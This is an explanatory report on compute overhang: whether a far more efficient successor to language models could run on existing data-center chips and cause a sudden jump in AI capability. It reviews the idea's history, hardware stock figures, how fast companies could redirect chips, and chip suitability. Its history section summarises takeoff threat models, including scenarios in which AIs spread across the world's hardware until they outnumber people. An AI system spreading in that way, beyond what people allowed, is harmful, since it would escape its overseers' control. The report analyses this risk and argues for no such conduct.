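# Compute overhang: what could happen if a more efficient kind of AI arrives after the data-center buildout

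## What is a compute overhang, and why would a new kind of AI create one?

A compute overhang is a stock of existing computing hardware that a new method of building AI could use far more effectively than the methods its owners bought it for. Writers on AI risk have discussed the idea since at least 2010, often under the names "hardware overhang" and "computing overhang". They worry that AI could become far more powerful in a short time, without any new construction, if a new program were very capable and needed very little computing power to run. Adding chips requires factories and takes years, but a program can spread across existing chips about as fast as people can copy it.

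The question is practical today because companies are filling data centers with chips for one kind of AI, the large language model. A language model learns to predict the next fragment of human text and then gets further training on chosen tasks. If another kind of AI could do the same work with a hundredth of the calculation, the buildings, power lines and chips would already be there when it arrived.

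### The terms

"Compute" means the amount of calculation that goes into training or running an AI system and, loosely, the hardware that supplies it. The unit of calculation is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and engineers rate hardware in FLOP/s, the number of these operations it performs per second. Training fits a model to data or experience, and inference is running the finished model each time someone gives it a question or a job. A new method might need little compute for training but a lot for inference, or the reverse, and the two cases would have quite different consequences.

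*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) separates two factors that determine how much AI performance a dollar buys. Hardware price performance determines how many operations a dollar buys, and algorithmic efficiency determines how well a model performs for a given number of operations. An overhang appears when algorithmic efficiency jumps after the money has been spent on hardware. The efficiency gain, g, is the factor by which the new method cuts the compute needed for the same result. Effective compute is the physical compute multiplied by g. If g is 100, or two orders of magnitude (factors of ten), one data center using the new method can do as much as a hundred using the old one.

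Something similar happens with night photography on phones. After a software update, a phone that took muddy pictures in the dark can take clear ones with the same lens and chip. Within a week or so, every phone of that model can do it, because people already own the hardware. How fast the improvement spreads doesn't depend on how fast the factory makes phones.

In this debate, a paradigm is a basic way of building AI, and a successor paradigm is a different one that would overtake language models. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do all kinds of intellectual work about as well as people can. Superintelligence is AI much better than the best humans at nearly all such work. Takeoff is AI's progress from roughly human ability to far beyond it, and a fast takeoff lasts months or less.

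### Where the idea came from

The argument is much older than today's language models. In *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, presented at a conference in Munich, Carl Shulman and Anders Sandberg (2010) examined a forecast by several AI researchers that human-level AI would probably exist before 2060. The researchers expected cheap processors to exceed the power of the human brain within a few decades, and the software for human-level AI to follow within another two. Critics usually attacked the claim about software, because people could have fast computers and still not know how to program a mind. Shulman and Sandberg asked what would follow if the critics were right.

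Sandberg's *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), a blog post about the talk, compares two cases. If hardware is the obstacle, the first human-level AI appears on about the largest computer its builders can afford. That leaves little computing power for more copies, and the AI can then improve only as fast as new hardware arrives. If the obstacle is software, some insight that takes decades to find, hardware meanwhile keeps improving and passes the level a human-level AI needs. When the insight comes, its discoverers can immediately run many copies, or a bigger or faster version. Sandberg concluded that AI should arrive gradually if it comes early and abruptly if it comes late, and thought it hard to argue coherently for an arrival that is both late and smooth.

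Others soon took up the idea. In *future technology merger or trainwreck* (2011), Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, said he expected the first AI to run on a computer several orders of magnitude faster than human-level intelligence requires. Luke Muehlhauser, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote of a "computing overhang" in a 2012 paper with Anna Salamon. *Why We Need Friendly AI* (2014), which he wrote with the philosopher Nick Bostrom, describes a scenario in which AIs spread across the world's hardware until they outnumber people, perhaps thinking thousands or millions of times faster. It lists this and recursive self-improvement, in which an AI skilled at designing AI keeps redesigning itself, as two reasons the transition might be sudden. An overhang doesn't require an AI that can rewrite its own code, only one that can be copied.

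Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, from the same year, included hardware in a general account of takeoff. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group summary of one chapter, explains that the rate at which a system's intelligence grows equals the effort going into improving it ("optimization power") divided by how hard it is to improve ("recalcitrance"). Hardware can make recalcitrance low, since a project may grow by orders of magnitude just by buying more hardware. Recalcitrance could also be very low if one last insight came when everything else was ready, which is close to the case of a new kind of AI. Bostrom defined a "fast" takeoff as one lasting minutes to days, a much stricter standard than months.

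Bostrom thought rapid hardware progress was bad on balance, partly because of the overhang. *Superintelligence 27*, from the same reading group, lists the effects he expected: a faster intelligence explosion, less opportunity to respond during it, less chance of limiting how much hardware an AI could reach, and better odds for small projects, which he thought were less likely to be careful. He saw one advantage, a higher chance that a single power would end up in charge and be able to coordinate.

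*Hardware overhang* (2018), by the research group AI Impacts, gives one of several definitions of the term now in use. It describes a situation in which enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems already exists by the time somebody develops the software. Once there is one such system, there are probably a great many. If the software instead arrives while hardware is still expensive, the first powerful AI is costly and stays rare.

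Language models fit the contrary case rather well. Their developers have pushed the largest training runs toward the limit of what they can afford, as Sandberg said the builders of a hardware-limited AI would. But the reason chips accumulate has changed since 2010. Early writers on overhangs assumed that Moore's law, the steady fall in the cost of computing, would make chips plentiful whether or not anyone made progress on AI. The AI industry now orders the chips itself, because language models work, and work better with more chips. So if a surplus exists today, it consists of machines already in use that a better method could take over.

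### One term, several meanings

Zach Stein-Perlman, in *Taboo “compute overhang”*, found no consensus on what the term means and advised people to spell out what they meant or avoid it. When he asked friends, the most common answer was that enough hardware for human-level AI already exists. He rightly thought this definition useless, because with arbitrarily good methods very little hardware would be enough, so the statement means nothing unless you specify how good the methods are.

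Stein-Perlman's own candidate definition was that an overhang exists to the extent that developers could quickly scale up the largest training runs. This definition concerns training and the hardware one laboratory could get, whereas the AI Impacts definition concerns inference and includes all the hardware that people could divert. A company that has put every chip it can get into one enormous training run has no overhang by Stein-Perlman's definition. Once the run ends, though, the same chips may be able to run a huge number of copies of the resulting model, which AI Impacts would call an overhang.

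A reply to Stein-Perlman's post proposed distinguishing between overhangs before and after the first AGI. A pre-AGI overhang exists if people could find an algorithm good enough for AGI before training runs reach the largest attainable size. That could be true already, either because current methods plus some obvious changes would suffice or because a major insight is within reach. A post-AGI overhang exists if the first AGI runs on wasteful algorithms. Its size is the difference between the intelligence the first AGI gets from its compute and what a better design would get from the same amount. Another reply listed seven further uses of the term, including the chance that "a couple hackers in a garage" make the breakthrough and the difference between the compute needed to build a system and the compute needed to run it.

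*Computing Overhang*, a reference page on the forum LessWrong, gives the definition closest to the meaning needed here. It defines an overhang as a situation in which new algorithms can use existing computing power far more efficiently than before. The page's example comes from a 2010 report by the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. Between 1988 and 2003, solving a benchmark production-planning model became 43 million times faster. Better hardware accounted for a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms for a factor of about 43,000. This shows that software can improve by more than four orders of magnitude on a fixed problem, but it is weaker evidence that such improvements happen suddenly. A factor of 43,000 is a little over fifteen doublings, so if the gains came evenly over the fifteen years, the algorithms doubled in speed about once a year.

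From here on, "compute overhang" means hardware already in place that a new method could use far better than the methods its owners bought it for. The term covers both training and inference. It is closest to the kind of pre-AGI overhang that exists because a major insight is missing, but if the first version of the new AI also wasted compute, there would be a post-AGI overhang too.

### The overhang that a pause might create

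Much of the recent argument about overhangs concerns a temporary ban on AI development rather than a new kind of AI. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (2023) describes the concern with an imaginary five-year ban on all progress in AI capabilities. Chips keep improving during the ban, so when it ends, developers can train much larger systems than before, and capabilities rise rapidly toward the old trend line. The size of this jump is disputed. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* compares two simple models. In the first, a lab that stops and restarts catches up to where it would have been. In the second, it resumes at its old rate and stays behind by the length of the pause. The paper places the truth somewhere between the two models, at an unknown point.

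If a law pauses AI development, an overhang can form because hardware improves while the method stays the same. A new kind of AI could create an overhang without a pause, because the method changes. This could happen even if all the hardware was in full use the day before the discovery. AI Impacts also separates the two cases, calling rapid growth from a new paradigm "a different concern". Evidence about one therefore does not transfer directly to the other. The same article argues that technologies seldom catch up after a ban, which is relevant to whether to pause AI but does not settle what would happen if a new method ran on existing chips.

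### The argument in five premises

Put as a list, the case for worrying about a successor paradigm runs like this:

1. Some method exists that can match or beat language models with far less compute.
2. Somebody finds it after the data-center buildout, when the hardware is already in place.
3. The method runs on the chips in those data centers.
4. Extra compute turns into extra capability, through more copies, faster ones or better-trained ones.
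5. All this happens faster than governments, companies and safety researchers can respond.

If all five hold, AI capability jumps and people are unprepared for it. Some of them can fail while the others still hold, and what remains depends on which ones fail.

A new kind of AI would create an overhang only if it needed far less compute than language models do. A method that outperformed language models but needed just as much compute would compete for chips like any other use, and its progress would depend on how fast data centers were built. The effects also depend on whether the savings come in training or inference. If training took little compute but inference still took a lot, many groups could build the new AI, but none could run it at large scale. If instead only inference took little compute, one or two rich developers might be able to put an enormous number of copies to work.

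The earlier in the buildout a new method arrives, the smaller the overhang. If it arrived halfway through, only half the hardware would be in place, and by Sandberg's reasoning the transition would likely be less abrupt. The method would still be just as efficient, and companies would presumably keep building, now for the new kind of AI.

If the chips in the data centers proved unsuitable for the more efficient method, the method would still work on other hardware, but it would not cause a sudden jump. Developers would have to order that hardware first, and the delay would give people time to prepare.

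More compute can let an AI's owners run more copies of it even if it doesn't make each copy more capable. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* (2018), an essay against Bostrom's case for a fast takeoff, points out that many algorithms gain little from additional processors unless someone can break them into steps that run at the same time. An AI built on such an algorithm might get no smarter or faster on a bigger machine. Its owners could still run a million copies, and a million competent workers add a great deal even if none is a genius. The premise that more compute brings more capability would fail completely only if the extra copies were also of little use, perhaps because their work has to wait for physical experiments.

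Critics have most strongly disputed how quickly an overhang would let AI improve. According to the *Critique*, Bostrom's overhang requires researchers to "leave money on the table". People with a promising system would work near the limit of the available hardware all along, rather than spend years developing it on modest machines and scale it up only once it was finished. A participant in the discussion under *Superintelligence 6* similarly objected that if hardware were cheap and helpful, it would be surprising for a project not to be using a lot of it already.

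This objection is strong if the machines are idle. It is weaker against the successor version, where the machines are busy with language models and their owners have little reason to give them to an unproven approach. A small group with an unfashionable idea might well be working on modest hardware. But the objection still applies, because once the idea showed promising results, it would start to attract money and chips, most likely before it reached human level. The world would then see a series of weaker versions running on growing amounts of hardware. Another participant in that discussion suggested that the right algorithm might not work at all until it is complete, but conceded that such a sudden jump would itself need explaining. Of the five premises, this one looks the least secure, and the danger depends on it more than on any other except the first.

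Someone who gave each premise a 70 percent chance, and treated them as independent, would give the whole argument about 17 percent. This is a useful check on a story that sounds plausible at every step, but the figure is probably too low because the premises are linked through the efficiency gain, g. A method a million times more efficient could run tolerably on badly suited chips, could waste most of them and still have more than enough, and could reach a high level before anybody outside the project noticed how much hardware it might use. Hardly any of this would be true if the gain were only three or five times.

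### Who is looking for a successor

The first two premises depend on somebody finding a new method, and well-funded people are trying. *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, a July 2026 article in the AI publication Transformer, surveys their efforts. It reports that language models continue to improve with scale, so the search rests largely on a conviction that people learn in some way these systems do not. The article uses driving as an example. Its writer qualified for a Florida license after 50 supervised hours at the wheel, while Waymo's driving system has covered more than 200 million miles on real roads and billions more in simulation, and still makes odd mistakes.

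One approach is to build world models, systems that learn how the world behaves from sight, sound and other observation and can predict what an action will lead to. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, is pursuing this approach at a startup called AMI Labs. His design, the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA), compresses what it observes into a more abstract description and drops unimportant detail, rather than trying to predict every pixel or word. A robot running one version, Meta's V-JEPA 2, learned to move particular objects on command without having seen them before. Google DeepMind has also announced plans for world models.

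The other main bet is reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from the results of its own actions. In its pure form, it needs no examples prepared by people. Language-model developers already use reinforcement learning as a late stage of training, while some of the new startups want to build on it from the ground up. It can also be combined with a world model, which would let a system try out actions in simulation before choosing one. This should reduce guesswork, but Transformer reports that it so far works only for fairly short and specific tasks. At least one of the startups has not disclosed what it is doing.

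A third line of thought starts from the brain. Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AI, thinks that the human cortex runs more or less one general learning algorithm and that researchers have not yet worked it out. His *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) revisits a scenario familiar from the debates of a decade or two ago, in which a small team with very little compute builds a system that goes from unimpressive to superintelligent in days, weeks or perhaps months. He considers this a real possibility, and guesses that human-level AI of this kind would need about one gaming graphics card.

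Language models, rather than people, might find the method that replaces them. If they did, the world would already have AI with at least the skills of a good researcher when the successor arrived.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has described the present as a return to the age of research, "just with big computers", which comes close to stating the second and third premises. These projects support the first premise less than they may seem to. Most are aimed at sample efficiency, the ability to learn from little data or experience, and a system can learn from very few examples while doing an immense amount of calculation on each. DeepMind describes the world models it plans as "massive". Of the people named here, only Byrnes forecasts that a new kind of AI will need little compute.

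## How much AI hardware exists, and how fast could it be switched to a new use?

The second premise, that the hardware will already be in place, is the easiest of the five to check because chip companies publish financial accounts and large data centers are visible in satellite images. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute, has used both sources to build public databases, which provide most of what outsiders know about the world's AI hardware.

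### The stock and its growth

AI chips differ so much in power that a plain count means little. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* therefore converts them into H100-equivalents, dividing the number of low-precision (8-bit) operations each chip can perform per second by the figure for Nvidia's H100, about 2 × 10¹⁵. The latest TPU, Google's in-house AI chip, counts as about 2.3 H100s. These figures are based on chip specifications, and real performance can differ. Most of the sales estimates could also be too high or too low by a factor of about 1.5.

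By the end of 2025, companies had bought about 20 million H100-equivalents, but fewer were running because chips take time to install. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that about 16 million were running if chips start running one quarter after they are sold, and about 12 million if they take two quarters.

The stock of AI hardware roughly tripled during 2025. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the computing power sold each quarter has been growing 2.5-fold a year, or doubling every nine months. Growth was faster in 2023, at about sixfold. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown since then, but they are not statistically significant.

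If the stock tripled in 2025, about 13 million of the 20 million were sold that year. Sales 2.5 times as large in 2026 would add about 33 million, bringing the total at the end of that year to a little over 50 million sold and perhaps 40 million running. This is a rough extrapolation and could easily be off by ten million.

The compute used in the largest training runs has grown faster than the stock of AI hardware. It has risen about fivefold a year since 2020, and training compute for the most notable models has risen 4.1-fold a year since 2010, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). The largest run of known size, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. At 30 percent of peak speed, all the hardware running at the end of 2025 could have done that much calculation in about 15 hours. Companies now disclose little about their training runs, but if the fivefold trend continues,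 the largest run of late 2026 would be about ten times bigger and would take the 2025 stock less than a week.

The comparison shows that a single training run uses only a small share of the world's AI hardware, although nobody could link chips in hundreds of separate buildings into one run. Stein-Perlman defines compute overhang by how quickly developers could scale up their largest runs, and by that definition there is already considerable overhang, even without a new method.

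### Where the chips are

The biggest sites each hold a few percent of the total. These are the five largest by computing power in Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, with the companies that use them:

| Site | Owner | Main users | H100-equivalents | Power for computing (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Memphis | SpaceXAI | SpaceXAI, Cursor, Anthropic | 1,475,000 | 1,246 |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle | OpenAI | 1,019,000 | 824 |
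| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | Anthropic | 818,000 | 1,037 |
| Prometheus, Ohio | Meta | Meta | 770,000 | 676 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | OpenAI, Microsoft | 769,000 | 636 |

Since August 2024, the computing capacity of the largest single site has doubled about every seven months. Epoch AI expects no site to be much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. It then expects a jump to around 3.5 million H100-equivalents when two sites now under construction open. A site's owner may divide it among several users and jobs, but if all of Colossus 2 worked on one training run, it could repeat the Grok 4 calculation in about a week.

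The American "hyperscalers" that run the largest data-center fleets (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Google alone has about a quarter of the world's total, and TPUs make up three quarters of Google's share. About 72 percent of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

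The companies that build the most advanced models use much less computing power than the hyperscalers own. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives median estimates for December 2025 of 1.74 million H100-equivalents for OpenAI, 1.58 million for Google DeepMind, 1.19 million for Anthropic, 1.0 million for Meta's superintelligence lab and 0.6 million for SpaceXAI. These add up to about 6.1 million, or 38 percent of the chips then running. The rest probably went to smaller developers, to systems that choose which advertisements and posts to show users, and to models for images, biology and robotics.

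Epoch AI expected spending on AI chips and data centers to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026, almost 1 percent of the world's economic output. As of June, the five hyperscalers were on course for their combined capital spending in the third quarter to exceed the cash from their operations, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers* research listing. They would then need to borrow or use savings to keep building at the same rate.

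By late 2025 the world's AI data centers could draw tens of gigawatts, comparable to New York State's peak demand, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). Each new generation of chips does more work per watt, but electricity use is still rising because companies are adding chips faster than efficiency improves.

### Almost none of it is spare

AI chips were scarce in 2026, so "overhang" here does not mean a stock of unused machines. The hourly price of renting an AI chip rose about 30 percent in the first months of the year, and Dwarkesh Podcast's *Why compute might get 10x more expensive* puts the rise in spot prices since February at more than 40 percent. Anthropic was so short of compute that it rented a whole data center, Colossus 1, from a competitor, as part of a deal worth up to $15 billion a year. According to Epoch AI, most leaders of large AI companies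 have said they want more chips than they can get. A shortage of the fast memory used in each chip was perhaps the tightest limit on production in late 2025.

Some AI hardware is unused at any given time. Large AI data centers typically draw 60 to 80 percent of the power they could, because of maintenance and idle periods. But those idle periods are scattered across machines and hours, so they could not all be combined into one big computer for a new method. The other spare hardware is chips that have been sold but are idle until someone installs them. At the end of 2025, these amounted to some 4 million H100-equivalents or more.

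How much hardware could be used for a new method therefore depends on who can reassign the machines and what they would lose by doing so.

### How much could one company redirect?

Research is the easiest use to interrupt, because no customer is waiting for the results. In 2025, OpenAI split its compute about equally between research and development, which includes training, and inference for its roughly one billion users. In 2024, most of its research compute went to experiments rather than the final training of models for release. Anthropic's split in 2025 was similar. Epoch AI estimates from press reports that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on compute for research and development and $2.7 billion on compute for inference.

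A company that believed it had found a much better method could pause most of those experiments within days, though it would lose some unfinished work and probably frustrate many researchers.

Cutting off customers costs far more. Anthropic's revenue had reached an annual rate of $30 billion by the end of March 2026, so a month without any service would have cost it $2.5 billion, and many customers would have left for good. A company might cut off free users first, or slow the service a little for everyone, while keeping its large contracts going. How much it cut would depend on how sure it was that the new method worked, and first results are seldom clear enough to be sure.

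Cloud companies own virtually all the chips that OpenAI and Anthropic use, but a tenant can generally choose which AI software to run on them. Owners are less free to reuse chips they have promised to customers. About half of Google's machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, partly for outside customers, and Google could not take all of that back for DeepMind without breaking contracts or waiting for them to end.

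The figures for December 2025 allow a rough estimate of the most that one company could move. The shares in this table are informed guesses about upper limits:

| Time | What the company could move | Share of the world's running AI compute |
|---|---|---|
| A week | Most of a leading developer's research and training compute | 3–5% |
| A month | All of that, and up to half of what serves its customers | 6–8% |
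| A year | Nearly everything a leading developer uses | about 10% |
| A year, for Google | Its whole fleet, if it could end or buy out its cloud contracts | up to 25% |

The one-week figure is probably the most optimistic. The company could free the chips that quickly, but its engineers would also need to make new software run across hundreds of thousands of them, and large runs of unfamiliar code tend to crash. Still, if the new method were 100 times as efficient, even 3 percent of the world's stock could do as much as three times the whole stock could with the old method.

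Leading developers could probably redirect more hardware by late 2026. OpenAI's computing power has been growing about fourfold a year, while the world's has been growing about 2.6-fold. At those rates, OpenAI's share would rise from 11 percent to around 17 percent. Epoch AI considered a simple case in which OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20 percent of the world's computing power and grow a third faster than the industry. They would use about 80 percent within five years, so a decision by either company would affect far more of the world's hardware.

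Meta has shown that a company can switch its own chips to a new use on a large scale. In mid-2025, outside analysts thought Meta split its compute about evenly between advanced AI and the systems that pick content and advertisements for its users. Late that year, the company made advanced AI a much higher priority. The balance has plausibly shifted since, though nobody outside the company has measured by how much. Meta made this change deliberately over some months, without a breakthrough prompting it to move faster.

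A small group that found the new method would have to start by renting machines, which is normally quick. Epoch AI noted in 2025 that Google Cloud took reservations for up to 1,024 TPUs, at most three days ahead. About a thousand H100s can supply around 10²⁴ FLOP in two months, similar to the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese language model. If the new method were a few hundred times more efficient than today's, that would match Grok 4. The group would need perhaps a few million dollars, and in a year when machines were as scarce as in 2026, it might also have to wait for them.

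### Why new construction would come too late

Beyond a few thousand chips, each larger step takes longer. Epoch AI's estimates from 2025 cover the time from planning an investment to using the result:

| What limits the developer | Size of investment | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Renting chips | under $30 million | about zero |
| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about 6 months |
| Building a data center | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
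| Building a very large data center or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrading a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Building an advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

As a rule of thumb, getting ten times as much compute takes about a year longer. Buyers have to negotiate for chips and then wait for delivery. A very large data center may need its own power plant, and the largest orders would exceed what existing chip factories can produce. Equipment to expand a factory takes 12 to 18 months to arrive, and then it has to be installed and made to work well.

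Builders can sometimes beat these times, as xAI did when it finished Colossus 1 in 122 days. But the usual figures have held up well since 2025. Epoch AI now gives 2.1 years for a gigawatt site, which is about the size of the largest in operation, and GlobeSt's *A new map tracks the race to build massive AI data centers* (2026) reports a range from just over one year to about 3.6 years.

The same analysis also forecast that long lead times would soon slow the growth of compute, because investors would want to see returns from one round of spending before paying for the next. That forecast looks weaker so far. At the time, OpenAI's spending on compute was growing about 2.2-fold a year. The company planned to spend $50 billion in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 total. Investors have evidently been willing to commit to the next round before seeing the results of the last.

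For a sudden breakthrough, lead times matter more than the forecast. Suppose a company demonstrates a much better method in January and orders a large data center the same week. It would probably open the next year or the year after. Until then, the company would have to use chips that already existed or that somebody had already ordered.

At present growth rates, deliveries from those earlier orders would add about a quarter to the world's stock every three months, so six months after the breakthrough there would be around 1.6 times as much hardware as on the day it happened. The company could outbid others for some of the new hardware. But the factories could not produce much more at short notice, and a factor of 1.6 is much smaller than an efficiency gain of ten or a hundred times. If the new method gave only a twofold gain, the ordinary buildout would match it within about nine months.

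This assumes that the new method can use the chips at all, which depends on the kind of calculation it needs.

### How long the chips last

Hardware bought today will be outdated if a more efficient kind of AI takes too long to arrive. Epoch AI analyzed leading chips since Nvidia's V100 and found a median of 3.9 years between a chip's release and the last frontier model trained on it, with a range of 2.3 to 4.5 years across designs. After that, newer chips do so much more for the same money and electricity that operators move the old ones to less demanding work. Many keep running for years, though how long they physically last is disputed.

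Old chips make little difference to the total because the stock is growing so fast. On the estimate above, hardware sold before 2025 would make up only about 13 percent of all AI hardware sold by the end of 2026.

If a more efficient kind of AI arrived in 2028, most of today's chips would still be in service, along with a larger number of newer ones. If it arrived in 2036, today's chips would provide very little of the available computing power. Even if growth slowed until computing power doubled only every two years, and every chip from 2026 still worked, those chips would account for about 3 percent of the total.

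The overhang could still be larger by then because companies replace aging chips. The amount of computing a dollar buys has doubled roughly every two and a half years since the early 2010s. At that rate, a dollar would buy 16 times as much in ten years. Buildings and power connections should also outlast the chips, so replacing the chips would be quicker than the original construction.

If the successor to language models arrives late, the hardware available to it will depend mainly on how much companies spend in the three or four years before. By then they might be buying far more than they are now, or far less if demand for language models has collapsed.

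## Would a new kind of AI run on chips built for language models?

Most of the world's AI chips could run a very different kind of AI, but it is less certain how fast, because they reach their rated speed on only one kind of calculation. The efficiency gain g counts operations, so the practical gain is smaller if the chips are poorly suited to the new method. If the method needs a hundredth of the operations but the chips carry them out twenty times more slowly, the practical gain is only fivefold.

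### What the chips do well and badly

Nearly all the computation in a language model is multiplication of matrices, which are large tables of numbers. Each entry in the result is a sum of products that doesn't depend on the other entries, so a chip can compute thousands of them at once. It can also use each number many times after fetching it from memory. Multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes about 2n³ operations and involves 3n² numbers, counting the result, or about 2n/3 operations per number. When n is 4,000, that is nearly 2,700.

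Chips need this reuse because they can do arithmetic much faster than they can fetch data from memory. An H100 can do about 2 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations a second, but its memory delivers only 3.35 trillion bytes a second, according to SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference*. To keep its arithmetic circuits busy, it has to do about 600 operations for every byte it fetches. A method that used each one-byte number for a single multiplication and addition would leave those circuits idle more than 99 percent of the time.

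The chips' speed also depends on low-precision arithmetic. Neural networks tolerate low precision, and the usual number formats have shrunk from 32 bits to 8 or 4, as Epoch AI reports. Each halving roughly doubles a chip's speed. A hardware study excerpted on Longterm Wiki estimates, from limited data, that circuits for 16-bit matrix multiplication are about ten times as fast as ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. Going down to 8 bits would make them about twenty times as fast. For a method that needed ordinary 32-bit arithmetic and had no use for matrices, the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 would therefore have the effective computing power of something like one million.

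Programs with many branches, where the next instruction depends on the data, also run badly on a GPU (the type of chip Nvidia makes, originally for graphics). A GPU's threads carry out the same instruction together in groups of 32, and when some need a different one, the others wait. Reading small items scattered across memory wastes most of each memory access. And if every step of a calculation needs the result of the one before, adding processors doesn't make it faster. An ordinary computer processor, or CPU, often handles such work better.

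### How much of the stock could change jobs

AI chips vary widely in how much they can do besides run language models. GPUs are the most flexible. IAPS's *How AI Chips Are Made*, a primer from a policy research group, describes them as executing parallel mathematics more generally, unlike chips made only for neural networks. Google's TPUs devote more of their area to a grid of multipliers through which numbers flow in a fixed rhythm. Amazon's chips use a similar grid. Amazon designs its Trainium line for training and its Inferentia line for inference, according to the newsletter article *Not all "AI Chips" do the same thing*.

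| Kind of chip | Examples | Share of AI compute sold by late 2025 | What it could run |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU | Nvidia, AMD | about 72% | Almost any parallel program, at full speed only for matrix work |
| Matrix accelerator | Google TPU, Amazon Trainium2, Huawei Ascend | about 27% | New methods made mostly of matrix multiplications |
| Inference chip | Amazon Inferentia | about 1% at most | Finished models of familiar kinds |
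| Single-model chip | Taalas | close to zero | The model in its circuits |

These shares come from Epoch AI's table of sales by chip, adjusted for a later correction in its *Changelog* that cut the estimated number of Trainium2 chips from about 2.5 million to 1.4 million. Sorting the chips into classes required judgment, and the figure for inference chips includes Amazon's first Trainium. The count omits smaller chipmakers, which produce many of the most specialized designs, so the last two shares may be somewhat low.

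Some chips are built to run a single language model. *Inference Blindness*, a newsletter post, reports that a 24-person team in Toronto shipped a chip with 100 times faster inference. The company, Taalas, builds one model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, into the chip itself. In 2024, TechPowerUp described a startup planning slightly less specialized chips, which would run only transformers, the design behind nearly all of today's language models. If chips like these came to dominate, much less hardware would be able to run a new kind of AI.

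The market has moved only a little in that direction. TPU shipments doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, to 2 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. If total sales have stayed on trend, TPUs made up a little over a fifth of the computing power sold in the third quarter, compared with about 18 percent of all computing power sold up to late 2025. OpenAI's first custom chip has also begun shipping, according to CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results*.

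TPUs are also more flexible than their place in the table might suggest. Google used them to train its Go-playing and protein-folding systems, neither of which is a language model. SemiAnalysis reported that Anthropic has committed to more than a million TPUs, mainly for training, which it would be unlikely to do if they could run only one fixed design. A method that did not suit TPUs would hurt Google most.

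### The hardware lottery

Existing chips also influence which new methods people find. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) uses its title to describe cases where a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. Its main example is neural networks. By the end of the 1980s, researchers had worked out most of the necessary algorithms, including backpropagation, the standard way of training a network. But common processors at the time were poor at matrix multiplication, and the field took decades to accept deep networks as promising.

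In 2012, a Google team used 16,000 CPU cores to train a network that recognized cats. A year later, another group did the same task with two CPU cores and four GPUs. Anyone who judged neural networks by their performance on CPUs would have badly underrated them. The late arrival of large collections of labeled images also held neural networks back, and Hooker concedes that it is hard to tell how an idea would have fared on different machines.

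Capsule networks, a design for computer vision, may have been unlucky in the same way. They contain unusual steps that run reasonably well on CPUs but extremely slowly on GPUs and TPUs, so researchers had little chance to find out whether they could beat ordinary networks. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) suggests that text diffusion, which drafts a whole passage and refines it in steps, could lose out to transformers for lack of efficient hardware. That example is weaker, because text diffusion models also consist largely of matrix multiplications and developers already run them on GPUs.

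The lottery makes the overhang argument's third premise more likely to hold, if anyone finds a successor at all. Researchers try out new ideas on the chips they can get. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026), which counts the chips that AI research papers mention, finds that Nvidia's challengers have not displaced it. An idea that runs a hundred times too slowly on an Nvidia chip will usually look like a bad idea, and its inventor will have trouble getting money or colleagues. The ideas that survive are mostly ones that would run well in the new data centers.

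The hardware lottery also makes it more likely that people overlook a good method for years while the data centers fill up. If the method needs a new chip, adopting it would be slow and fairly conspicuous, because design alone typically takes two to three years and $30–80 million by the estimate Hooker cites, and then somebody has to manufacture the chip in quantity. If someone instead finds a way to run the old method on existing chips, as happened with neural networks, the delay will only have made the overhang larger.

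### How long would the translation take?

A reader of Byrnes's *Foom & Doom 1* asked whether a design far from today's neural networks could still make use of GPUs or would need new hardware. Byrnes doubted that GPUs would be the best chips for the next paradigm but expected them to work well enough after some research on the software. He thought this research would happen early, while outsiders still considered the project irrelevant. Another commenter agreed that researchers could translate almost any design into a form that runs efficiently on GPUs or TPUs, even one that mixes neural networks with explicit symbols and rules. But the commenter thought that devising the translation and carrying it out might take years if the original form was too inefficient.

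The history of GPUs partly supports both of them. In 2004, Kyoung-Su Oh and Keechul Jung ran a neural network on an ordinary graphics card, according to the timeline in KubeDojo's *The Graphics Hack*. Eight years passed before a network trained on GPUs won the main image-recognition contest and the wider field took notice. But for most of that time only a few people were trying, and their programming tools were primitive. After Google trained a neural network on 16,000 CPU cores, researchers took about a year to move the task to GPUs.

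State-space models are a more recent case. A transformer looks back over all the earlier text, while a state-space model reads in order and carries forward a fixed-size summary. In its simplest form, this is a long chain of dependent steps, which GPUs handle badly. When Albert Gu and Tri Dao introduced a state-space model called Mamba in 2023, they reorganized the chain so that much of it could run in parallel. The following year they restricted the mathematics a little further to suit the chip, turning most of the work into matrix multiplication. This made the core of the model two to eight times faster, and the model remained competitive with transformers on language. Two people did this in well under a year, which lends some support to Byrnes's view, though Mamba was already closely related to other neural networks.

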